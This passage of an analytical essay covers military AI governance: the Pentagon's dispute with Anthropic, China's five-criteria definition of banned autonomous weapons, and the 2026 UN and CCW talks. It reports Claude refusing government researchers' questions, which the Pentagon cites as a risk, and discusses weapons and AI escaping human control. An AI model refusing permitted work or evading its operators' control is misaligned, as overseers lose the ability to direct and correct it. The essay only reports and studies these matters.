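The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary. This puts a person on the loop rather than in it. Commanders stay accountable, but an article for the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the memorandum has the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, hold them to account. Trump also accuses unnamed competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. He gives no evidence, and the many *PLA Daily* articles that insist on the commander's final authority cast at least some doubt on the charge as it applies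 to China.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that the Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine foresees a move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor it. It says that the speed of war and the progress of America's rivals may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. Chinese writers on the battlefield singularity reason in much the same way.

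A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be true of the systems in use, but the directive does not require it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command in September and wants it by October 2027.

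It is also unclear which systems the rule should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. Otherwise an army could avoid the review by running that software in a command post and sending its orders to an ordinary missile.

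### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The American rule binds the armed forces, but the software increasingly comes from private companies, which may want to set their own limits on its use. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

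The two demands conflict because a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful. American law does not forbid such weapons in general, and the directive sets out how to get one approved. Anthropic's objection differed from the campaigners'. In a public statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, but accepted that the country might one day need them. The Pentagon insisted on the freedom to let AI control such weapons, although it says its AI does not do this.

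By then Claude was already running on classified military systems. American forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove its limits, and the company refused in February. On 3 March he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which kept its products out of Pentagon contracts, including other companies' work for the Pentagon.

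Anthropic challenged the declarations in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them. The judge found that the declaration had no legal basis and that it punished the company for its public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

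The difference comes largely from the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington judges therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. They also concluded that Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

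The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence the majority found sufficient. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge held that this law, too, requires a malicious motive.

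Both sides could say they were defending human control. Anthropic wanted to keep an unreliable model from killing people without supervision. The Pentagon wanted its commanders, not a company or its software, to decide what a weapon does. Trump sided with the Pentagon in the June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict military AI and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy.

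Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the court on 18 November to deny the request.

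Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the law at issue in the Washington case. Both courts have ruled only on how the government may treat a supplier that does not want to help build fully autonomous weapons, not on whether such weapons are acceptable.

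### Europe's different answers

The United States has long opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It prefers national rules and voluntary commitments, arguing that the existing laws of war apply to every weapon. Austria has been among the most active European supporters of a binding treaty, and the European Parliament called for one in 2018.

France and Germany support rules with two levels, which they proposed in 2022 with five other European countries, including the Netherlands and Norway. States would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. The ICRC's plan is similar but would ban a much larger category of weapons. For example, the ICRC would ban a drone that hunts soldiers inside a zone chosen by an officer, because it attacks people. The French and German proposal could allow the same drone under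 restrictions, because it is still part of a chain of command.

Britain's position falls between those of the continental governments and Washington. In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a term about as flexible as the American "appropriate". It did not accept that this requires a new treaty.

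Europeans who support a treaty on autonomous weapons also have to consider Russia. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite as a model. These countries had joined when a land war with Russia seemed unlikely. A ban on autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure, and Ukraine's need for drones that keep working despite jamming makes it harder to persuade governments that expect Russia to attack them next.

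### Who may kill, and who answers for it

These arguments are distinctive because they would apply even to a weapon that worked reliably. If an army built a drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier, could not be jammed or deceived, and turned back as soon as its commander recalled it, it would solve most of the problems that PLA engineers write about. Campaigners would still object if the drone chose which soldiers to kill, and lawyers would still ask who had judged the expected civilian deaths acceptable. Strategists might worry more than before, because such a good weapon would make it tempting to start a war.

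Suppose that a different drone misses a recall order and sinks a warship an hour after a ceasefire. A person chose the ship, and it was a lawful target at the time. A PLA commander's most urgent question would be how to make the next recall work. A Western lawyer would ask whether the officer who launched the drone could have foreseen the failure, and whether he, the manufacturer or the state is responsible for the sailors' deaths.

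Western writers usually begin with the right to kill and responsibility for killing. Some Chinese authors also ask who is responsible, but most of the articles in the CNA survey did not raise ethical problems.

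## China's definition of a banned weapon and its record in negotiations

Chinese diplomats also focus first on machines escaping human control, rather than on whether machines should be allowed to kill. Since 2018 they have defined the weapon they would ban so narrowly that it is hard to name one in service. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2014. Each of the convention's protocols restricts a particular kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

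### Five criteria, all of them required

In April 2018 China submitted a paper that describes LAWS by five characteristics, which Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them with small changes:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
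- Autonomy: nobody intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, there is no way to stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution: the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

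In 2022 China suggested a legal ban on autonomous weapons that have all five of the characteristics it listed. A weapon that lacked even one of them would fall outside the ban.

China's definition is narrow enough to exclude ordinary anti-personnel mines. They are lethal, work without an operator, and kill children as readily as soldiers, and most types can't be switched off from a distance, but they do not learn. The definition also excludes the Israeli Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s and which is closer to what people usually mean by an autonomous weapon, because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

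Armies have their own reasons to avoid some of these characteristics. Before fielding a weapon, engineers normally stop its software from learning, because their test results would no longer apply if the software changed. A weapon that attacked regardless of its target would also kill its owner's troops. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on weapons that attack indiscriminately and also have the other four characteristics would add little to existing law.

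Some of the wording is also ambiguous, because China's diplomats do not define when a "task" begins. If it begins when an officer chooses the search area, a person has exercised control over every Harpy ever launched, but if it begins after launch, no one has. The wording also leaves unclear whose expectations a learning weapon must exceed, since the engineers who trained it may expect behaviour that surprises the soldiers who use it. China acknowledged part of this problem in 2022 by asking for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution.

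The lethality criterion excludes much of what could turn a crisis into a war. Software that disables a foreign server or jams a radar carries no lethal payload, even if it convinces the other side that a raid is coming. China argued in 2022 that discussions which strayed from lethality would go against the convention's purpose. That is a reasonable view of a treaty on conventional weapons, but it means even a broader version of the ban would not cover most of a chain of automated responses.

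### A swarm that may not hear the order to stop

Suppose an operator sends 200 armed drones to search an area for enemy radars. As in the earlier ceasefire example, the operator can order the drones to stop, but an average of ten never receive the command, this time because of jamming.

The swarm is clearly lethal. It probably does not meet the autonomy criterion, because the operator supervised it until the jamming began. The termination criterion is harder to apply, because a stop command works on most of the drones but nobody can stop the ten that are out of contact. China's wording fits a weapon with no off switch better than one whose off switch sometimes fails, though a lawyer could argue either side.

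The swarm more clearly fails the other two criteria. The drones attack only radars, at least when their software works. They change their routes and divide tasks among themselves as the battle develops, but their software stays the same throughout the mission. The swarm therefore meets at least one criterion and at most three, so China's ban would not apply.

China's proposed ban would not apply to the swarm even if the engineers removed the stop command. The swarm would then be a lethal weapon that nobody could recall, but it would still distinguish radars from other objects and would still not learn. So although "impossibility of termination" is on China's list, China has not proposed a general ban on weapons that people cannot stop.

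### Weapons that are neither acceptable nor unacceptable

China's 2022 paper was its first to the expert group that divided autonomous weapons into two categories. States would prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, those with all five characteristics, and regulate "acceptable" ones. An acceptable weapon can have a high degree of autonomy, but it must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it "at any time", and it must comply with the basic rules of war, such as distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

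The jammed swarm fails this test if "at any time" is read literally, because some of its drones will almost certainly miss the order. It would then be neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" under China's definitions.

Many other weapons also fall into neither category. A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which makes 16 combinations. China would ban one of these. At most two could count as acceptable, because an acceptable weapon has to be controlled, stoppable and discriminating, and these two differ only in whether the weapon learns. That leaves at least 13 in neither category. Some are unlikely in practice, but others cover the anti-personnel mine, the swarm without a stop command and possibly the Harpy.

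China writes in the paper that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that other weapons may also be unacceptable, which would narrow the gap, or that a weapon must meet further conditions before a ban applies, which would widen it. The sentence that suggests a ban refers to weapons with all five characteristics, so it is safer to assume that China's offer covers only those weapons.

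Read literally, China's standard for acceptable weapons is stricter than the American rule because it requires that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. The Pentagon could approve a drone that searches a valley without a radio link, but that drone would not be acceptable under China's text because nobody could suspend it during the search. However, China would let each country choose its own measures according to its national situation, so the PLA would decide whether it can stop its own swarms well enough to meet the standard.

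China also says in the paper that armies want autonomy so they can depend less on people and outside resources and survive better on the battlefield. Engineers who build swarms to withstand jamming have the same aims. China warns that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. It asks experts to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons that attack people from those that attack equipment. The ICRC bases a ban on the second distinction, while China only wants the experts to discuss it.

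### Two readings of the Chinese position

Some observers think the definition lets China support a ban without giving anything up. In Geneva on 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but stressed that it did not mean a ban on their development. Kania reports that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. She points out that the diplomats' definition is much narrower than the entry for "AI weapons" in the PLA's own dictionary.

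Kania also suggests that China's call for a ban is motivated by "legal warfare", the PLA's practice of using international law to restrain its opponents while trying to avoid being restrained itself. The call puts pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence on weapons policy. China looks responsible by comparison if they refuse, and it loses nothing it has built if they agree.

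China's decision to seek a ban only on use is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem. China's model is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which bans their use and transfer but not their development. China joined that protocol even though its state-owned arms maker Norinco had been offering such a laser, the ZM-87, for export. A ban on use can therefore require a country to give something up. Such a ban is harder to trust with software, however, because an army could keep a fully autonomous mode in its drones and switch it on during a war.

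On the other reading, China's diplomats chose the five criteria because they describe what China really fears. A weapon that cannot be stopped and learns beyond human expectations resembles the AI described in the Chinese internet regulator's safety framework, which gathers resources and competes with humans. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an online forum, quotes an article from the *Chinese Journal of International Politics* that describes the definition's threshold as extremely high. However, the Chinese delegates interviewed for the article did not think the definition was narrow.

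A diplomat is unlikely to tell foreign researchers that his country's proposal was empty, so the interviews alone prove little. But even Kania, who is sceptical of the diplomacy, doubts that the PLA would unleash fully autonomous killer robots, because its command culture is built on centralised control. The 2018 paper recommends human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing "caused by breakaway from human control", which Chinese officers who worry about AI would readily accept.

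Both readings can be true, since a government may honestly fear a machine that it has no plans to build. A Chinese proposal to limit its own weapons would help distinguish them. If Beijing's main concern is losing control, it should want to ban any lethal weapon that nobody can stop, whether or not the weapon learns. Such a ban would affect Chinese projects, including the CETC swarm whose engineers say it can finish its mission "even with zero signal". China did not propose this in 2018 or 2022, which suggests that it takes the danger seriously but has defined its ban to exclude the weapons likely to pose that danger first.

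### From a call for a treaty to unsigned declarations

China's support for new law has been inconsistent. In December 2016 it told the other CCW parties it favoured a binding protocol on the use of LAWS "to fill the legal gap", again with blinding lasers as the model. China left this out of its April 2018 paper, which referred only to applying general legal norms. A few days later its delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol, and in 2022 China again raised the idea of a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics.

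The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) took China's 2018 announcement as support for a ban. It added China, along with Austria, Colombia and Djibouti, to its list of supporting countries, which grew from 22 to 26. Its later report on the meeting still listed China among the supporters of a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But China and most campaigners disagreed about what "fully autonomous" meant. Most campaigners meant any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human control, while China had just excluded nearly all of those from its definition.

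The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) recommended that the expert group identify characteristics of LAWS instead of negotiating a definition, but in 2022 China called the definition "the key of negotiating any practical control measures". Both approaches can delay a treaty. Without a definition, states cannot tell which weapons a treaty would restrict, but if all 128 parties must first agree on one, a single government can delay the rest of the negotiations.

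In December 2021 China broadened its focus with a position paper on regulating military AI. The disarmament ambassador Li Song said the paper covered research and development as well as deployment and use, according to China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences (CGTN, 2021). He called it China's first proposal on the subject and the first of its kind under the CCW. China urged the major powers in particular not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. This was a political appeal rather than a draft rule, and it was aimed mostly at a country with a more advanced army.

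Other governments began to look for agreement outside the CCW in February 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain in The Hague. China and the United States both endorsed its closing "call to action", which committed them to little beyond further discussion. At the same summit, the United States presented its own voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Dozens of states, most of them friendly to the United States, joined the declaration that year, but China did not.

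Under one of the declaration's commitments, states that join should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. This closely matches what Chinese diplomats say they want, because a system that can be shut down avoids the "impossibility of termination" on China's list. China is very unlikely to have objected to this commitment. A more likely obstacle is that Washington wrote the text and invited others to sign it.

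At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a similar principle in a bilateral statement with Biden. This again suggests that China cares about who writes a text and who else signs it, as well as its content. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States did.

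Meanwhile, China continued to present itself as a supporter of regulation. In a paper for the CCW parties, China (2025) described its approach to governing military AI as consistently "responsible and constructive" and wrote that armies should use AI in ways that help maintain peace and minimise collateral casualties. Almost no government would object to these principles, and they do not determine whether a particular swarm would be permitted.

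### The defence ministry and *The Terminator*

The most vivid official Chinese warning about weapons escaping human control came in March 2026, when the defence ministry called for human primacy in the military use of AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned of a future like the one in *The Terminator*, the American film in which a military AI turns against humanity.

The Chinese officer was criticizing the United States, where Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk that month. He could therefore defend human control by criticizing a public American dispute, though no Chinese company could openly refuse the PLA as Anthropic had refused the Pentagon.

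Jiang did not apply the principle to any Chinese weapon, although CETC presented its Atlas swarm in the same month. The ministry could say that somebody was watching the Atlas test and that the swarm was under human control. The spokesman did not explain what control requires, so nobody can check whether the test met his principle.

The film's machines fit China's five criteria better than any real weapon does. They kill, take no orders from people, cannot be switched off and get better at their task. The statement and the definition both describe this worst case and omit the more ordinary ways PLA authors expect to lose control, such as a false target or a lost radio link.

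China also hosts its own security discussions, including the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, which brings together Chinese and foreign officers and officials and met for the 13th time in September 2026. Lauber, vice president of the ICRC, spoke there at a session on risks to the Asia-Pacific (*Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, 2026). The ICRC, which wants to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, was thus able to address Chinese officers in Beijing. But the forum is a conference rather than a negotiation, and China takes on no legal obligations by hosting it.

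### The vote of October 2026

The United Nations General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted in favour and China abstained.

Nearly three years later, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, dates the vote to 29 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China abstained, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia.

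In the same article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". By abstaining, Beijing avoided joining Washington and Moscow in opposing a popular resolution, without supporting a text that called for more than its own narrow ban. The forum may also have mattered, since China can block a protocol in the CCW but not a resolution in the General Assembly.

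### What the review conference decided

The CCW parties then had to decide whether to negotiate. They hold a review conference only every five years, and the seventh took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group had adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September, which gave the parties a text to work from. The group had left open whether the instrument would be binding.

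The elements were already a compromise. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before an attack. A supervisor receiving 12,000 proposals an hour could not have met this requirement, so removing it keeps large swarms compatible with whatever the parties eventually adopt.

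Governments disagreed on the timetable. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years. The United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

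Russia kept the parties from adopting an agenda on the conference's first morning by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. Once the talks began, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the wording is detailed and agrees with press reports on the result.

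By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which meant delegates had not agreed on it. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer required it to be binding. Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were deleted.

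The conference finally agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument by consensus. The experts may recommend making it a binding protocol, but the parties would have to agree to that too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the parties had never before agreed to produce an instrument on autonomous weapons but have not promised that it will restrict any.

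The United States did not get the five years it wanted, but it prevented a requirement that the instrument be binding. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Diplomats at the talks accused Russia of bad faith but thought the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian. The American delegation would not accept a binding treaty, but it told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control that week.

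According to the same report, China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. The report groups China with Iran, Ukraine and the European members of NATO, so it is unclear how far China's support went. It also counts France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, whereas WGCU lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for one, so any summary of countries' positions calls for caution. Løvold does not mention China, which suggests that it was not the main obstacle in the last hours.

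China risked little by being open to a protocol, because Russia was certain to object and China would keep its own veto over the text. If negotiations had started, Chinese diplomats could have insisted on their five criteria. China's behaviour in October and November is consistent if it prefers a narrow treaty in a forum where it can block a broad one.

Treaty supporters may now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would not need Russia's consent and could be much stricter. But China, Russia and the United States joined neither of those earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Campaigners hope it would still put pressure on them, as the landmine treaty did on the United States, which reduced its stockpiles without joining.

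### Four positions compared

Chinese diplomats and Chinese military authors worry about different things, and each group has something in common with one of the two Western groups. The table simplifies all four positions, since members of each group disagree among themselves.

| | Main danger | Meaning of control | What to ban | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese diplomats** | A machine that kills indiscriminately, learns and cannot be stopped | People can suspend the weapon at any time, but each state chooses its own safeguards | The use of weapons that meet all five criteria | The CCW, where China has a veto |
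| **Chinese military authors** | Unreliable or deceived software, unintended escalation and, for a few, AI that surpasses its supervisors | The commander has the final decision and the responsibility, though machines may handle tactical details | Usually nothing; they recommend testing, training and better technology | Mostly the PLA's own rules and procedures |
| **US government** | Unintended attacks, and falling behind rivals | "Appropriate" human judgement, which a commander can exercise before launch | No new category of weapon | National rules and non-binding international texts |
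| **Treaty campaigners** | Machines that kill people without a human decision, with nobody to hold responsible | A person understands and judges the use of force in its context | Weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control | A binding treaty, in the CCW or outside it |

All four would reject a weapon that met China's five criteria. They also agree on much of the engineering. A Chinese officer, a Pentagon reviewer and a campaigner would all prefer a drone with a working stop command and a known error rate. This agreement is useful for preventing accidents, even without a shared view of when killing is permissible.

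The disagreements emerge over weapons that work well, such as a drone that hunts enemy soldiers inside a zone for 30 minutes, recognises them accurately and cannot receive a recall order. Campaigners would ban it because it targets people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists this among the bans they want, along with one on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The Pentagon could approve the drone if an officer had chosen the zone carefully. China's ban would not cover it because it neither kills indiscriminately nor learns, even though nobody can suspend it. A PLA engineer might still want to give it a better radio so that it could be recalled.

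If the drone attacked only radars and had a reliable stop command, most of the dispute would disappear. Campaigners would still want limits on where and for how long it could fly. American rules already require commanders to set such limits in some form, but campaigners would want them in a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls a negotiation with a deadline the only credible way to address the danger. The United States would rather write its own limits, and China's 2022 paper also leaves each state to regulate acceptable weapons.

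Beijing and Washington are therefore closer to each other than either is to the campaigners on the weapons that armies are building. They differ mainly over whether to have a new law. China is willing to ban one extreme kind of weapon, while the United States opposes a new binding ban, even though it could probably accept one that narrow without cancelling a programme.

The difference between China's diplomats and its military authors is less obvious. China's proposed ban would not cover any of the dangers that the military authors mostly write about. They recommend tests, training and procedures inside the PLA. Under the system of national measures that China proposed in 2022, foreign governments would have no right to inspect any of these.

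## What Chinese military writing does and does not prove

Outsiders have to rely mostly on what China publishes to learn how the PLA tests autonomous weapons and what its officers are allowed to do with them. This material ranges from a spokesman's formal answers to remarks by anonymous experts, and foreign reports often attribute all of it to "the Chinese military".

### How much authority each text has

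The documents that bind officers are the Central Military Commission's regulations and operational doctrine, and very few of them are public. In November 2020, for example, the commission issued a trial outline for joint operations, which the defence ministry announced but did not publish. The table ranks the main kinds of text from most to least authoritative.

| Text | Who is behind it | What it can show |
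|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and regulations | The Central Military Commission | What officers must do, though outsiders seldom see more than a title |
| Ministry statements and papers for the UN | The government | The position China wants other governments to hear |
| Textbooks such as *Science of Military Strategy* | Editors at a military university or institute | What the PLA teaches its officers |
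| *PLA Daily* articles | Individual contributors, and editors who answer to the commission | Which opinions the institution is willing to print |
| Military and defence-industry journals | Individual researchers | Which problems specialists are working on |
| Anonymous experts in the press | One person, as a reporter quotes him | That somebody holds this view |

The most authoritative public texts are usually the least frank. When a ministry spokesman says that people must control weapons, he commits the ministry to a principle but gives no details. The Dalian specialists who complained that the navy keeps some of its data on paper made no commitment on anyone's behalf, but they revealed more about how well a Chinese targeting system might work. Journal articles are therefore better evidence than ministry statements of what could go wrong, although the statements are better evidence of what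 China has promised.

Even official wording can differ between Chinese and English. Tencent News carried the ministry's March 2026 statement in both languages. In the English text, the spokesman Jiang Bin says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. In the Chinese text, he gives only the broader principle that people should lead in military uses of AI. The difference may be a slip, because Sina Finance reported Jiang saying in Chinese in September that weapons must always remain under human control. Neither the March statement nor the September one defines control.

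Armies have good reason to keep their rules for using weapons secret. An enemy who knew that a drone turns back after ten minutes without a signal would jam it for longer than that. The United States also keeps such rules secret, although it publishes its procedure for approving autonomous weapons. The PLA could have a strict rule on recalling swarms and never mention it, and even a large number of essays on the commander's authority would not prove that such a rule exists.

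*PLA Daily* came closer than usual to discussing such rules in July 2025, in a passage on humanoid robots that Deutsche Welle quotes at length. The passage suggests varying a robot's permission to fire according to the target, place, time and degree of harm. For example, a robot that finds an enemy soldier could either wait for a person to verify the target and give permission, or issue a warning and fire if the warning had no effect. No person approves the shot in the second option. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* (2026) mentions only the human verification, so English-language readers could think the proposal more cautious than it is. Both options are a contributor's examples, not PLA rules.

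A text is evidence that a rule exists only if the PLA would be less likely to publish the text without the rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the PLA has a strict recall rule. The chance that it publishes essays on the commander's authority might be 90 percent if it has the rule and 80 percent if it doesn't, because the essays also please the Party. Reading them should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 53 percent, which is why many articles of the same kind can add up to weak evidence. An internal report on a failed recall test would be stronger evidence. If the chance of such a report were 60 percent with the rule and 20 percent without it, reading one would raise the estimate from 50 to 75 percent.

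### Worry, borrowing or diplomacy

Chinese military writers may issue these warnings because they are worried, because they are repeating Western literature, or because Beijing wants to restrain the United States.

The best evidence of real worry would be a text written for colleagues that admits a Chinese failure and recommends a sacrifice to fix it. The journal articles in the CSET survey come fairly close, because Chinese specialists wrote them for each other and admitted gaps in the PLA's data and testing. *PLA Daily*'s complaint that some units store new equipment away like treasure also embarrasses the PLA, so it is unlikely to have been invented for foreign readers.

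Most of these admissions are about weapons that work badly or soldiers who don't know how to use them. Writers who warn about escalation, including those in Bresnick's review, usually discuss AI or great powers in general and do not name a Chinese system that could start a war. Admitting a weakness, even a real one, can also benefit the author. An engineer who calls for a test site, for example, may hope to run it. Texts that the PLA circulates only internally would be better evidence, but few reach foreign researchers, and those that do are often years old.

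Borrowing is easiest to recognise when authors repeat the same foreign examples and mistakes. Rong and Hu's essay on AGI, for example, repeats a mistake that Western journalists had made about an American wargame. Ten Chinese articles that cite the same American wargame still provide the results of only one experiment.

Writers can sincerely hold fears they have borrowed from others. American engineers also borrow when they quote Hinton, and Scharre uses "battlefield singularity", a term his own research centre made known by studying Chinese authors. Borrowing also doesn't explain the complaints about paper records at Chinese naval units, which no foreign scholar could have supplied.

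If the purpose is to restrain Washington, one would expect criticism only of others, statements timed for foreign audiences, and a tone that changes with diplomatic needs. The defence ministry's statements fit this pattern best. In March, Jiang responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* adds that the Pentagon had also cleared Elon Musk's Grok for use in a classified setting. Because China is behind in AI, it was easy for Jiang to oppose using a lead in the technology to pursue "absolute military dominance", as TRT World quotes him.

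On 24 September the ministry again answered a question about American military AI. Jiang repeated that people must keep control, but the version of his answer carried by Sina Finance has no reference to *The Terminator* and no criticism of Washington. Xi was visiting the United States that week. Diplomacy probably influenced the tone, though two statements are a small sample. Diplomacy is a much less convincing explanation for technical papers in obscure Chinese journals, or for hundreds of articles telling Chinese officers that they remain responsible.

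One text can also fit all three explanations. In *人形机器人上战场* ("Humanoid robots go to the battlefield"), published in China Youth Daily on 29 October 2026, Wu Minwen asks whether leaders will start wars more casually once casualties hardly matter, and whether a captured humanoid is a prisoner of war or a piece of equipment. He is probably the NUDT professor of the same name who wrote about swarms of tens of thousands of drones.

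Wu writes in Chinese for a domestic newspaper and describes practical weaknesses, such as jamming, hacking and short battery life, which suggests real professional interest. Western critics of autonomous weapons had already argued that robots make wars easier to start. A reader who knew only this article would think the danger came from abroad, because Wu names only the armies of the United States, France and India as developing humanoids and does not mention the PLA's own work, which Reuters had described seven weeks earlier.

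### The chatbot experiment of January 2024

Sometimes the problem is a foreign report about a Chinese text rather than the text itself. On 12 January 2024, *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, described a seemingly alarming experiment. It reported that researchers at the PLA's Information Engineering University had tested a military AI on two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. The military AI turned reports from sensors and frontline units into words or pictures, sent them to the commercial models and wrote its own follow-up questions. The entire process was "completely free of human involvement".

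At the end of the article, a computer scientist in Beijing who did not want to be named warned that language models could be dangerous if they had unrestricted access to military networks and secret knowledge about equipment. He added that without great care, the scenario in the *Terminator* films "may really come true".

Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in Hong Kong on the next trading day, reducing its market value by about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars. The company said it had no partnership with the university and did not know about the project. It said that if the researchers had used its model, they must have used the public version.

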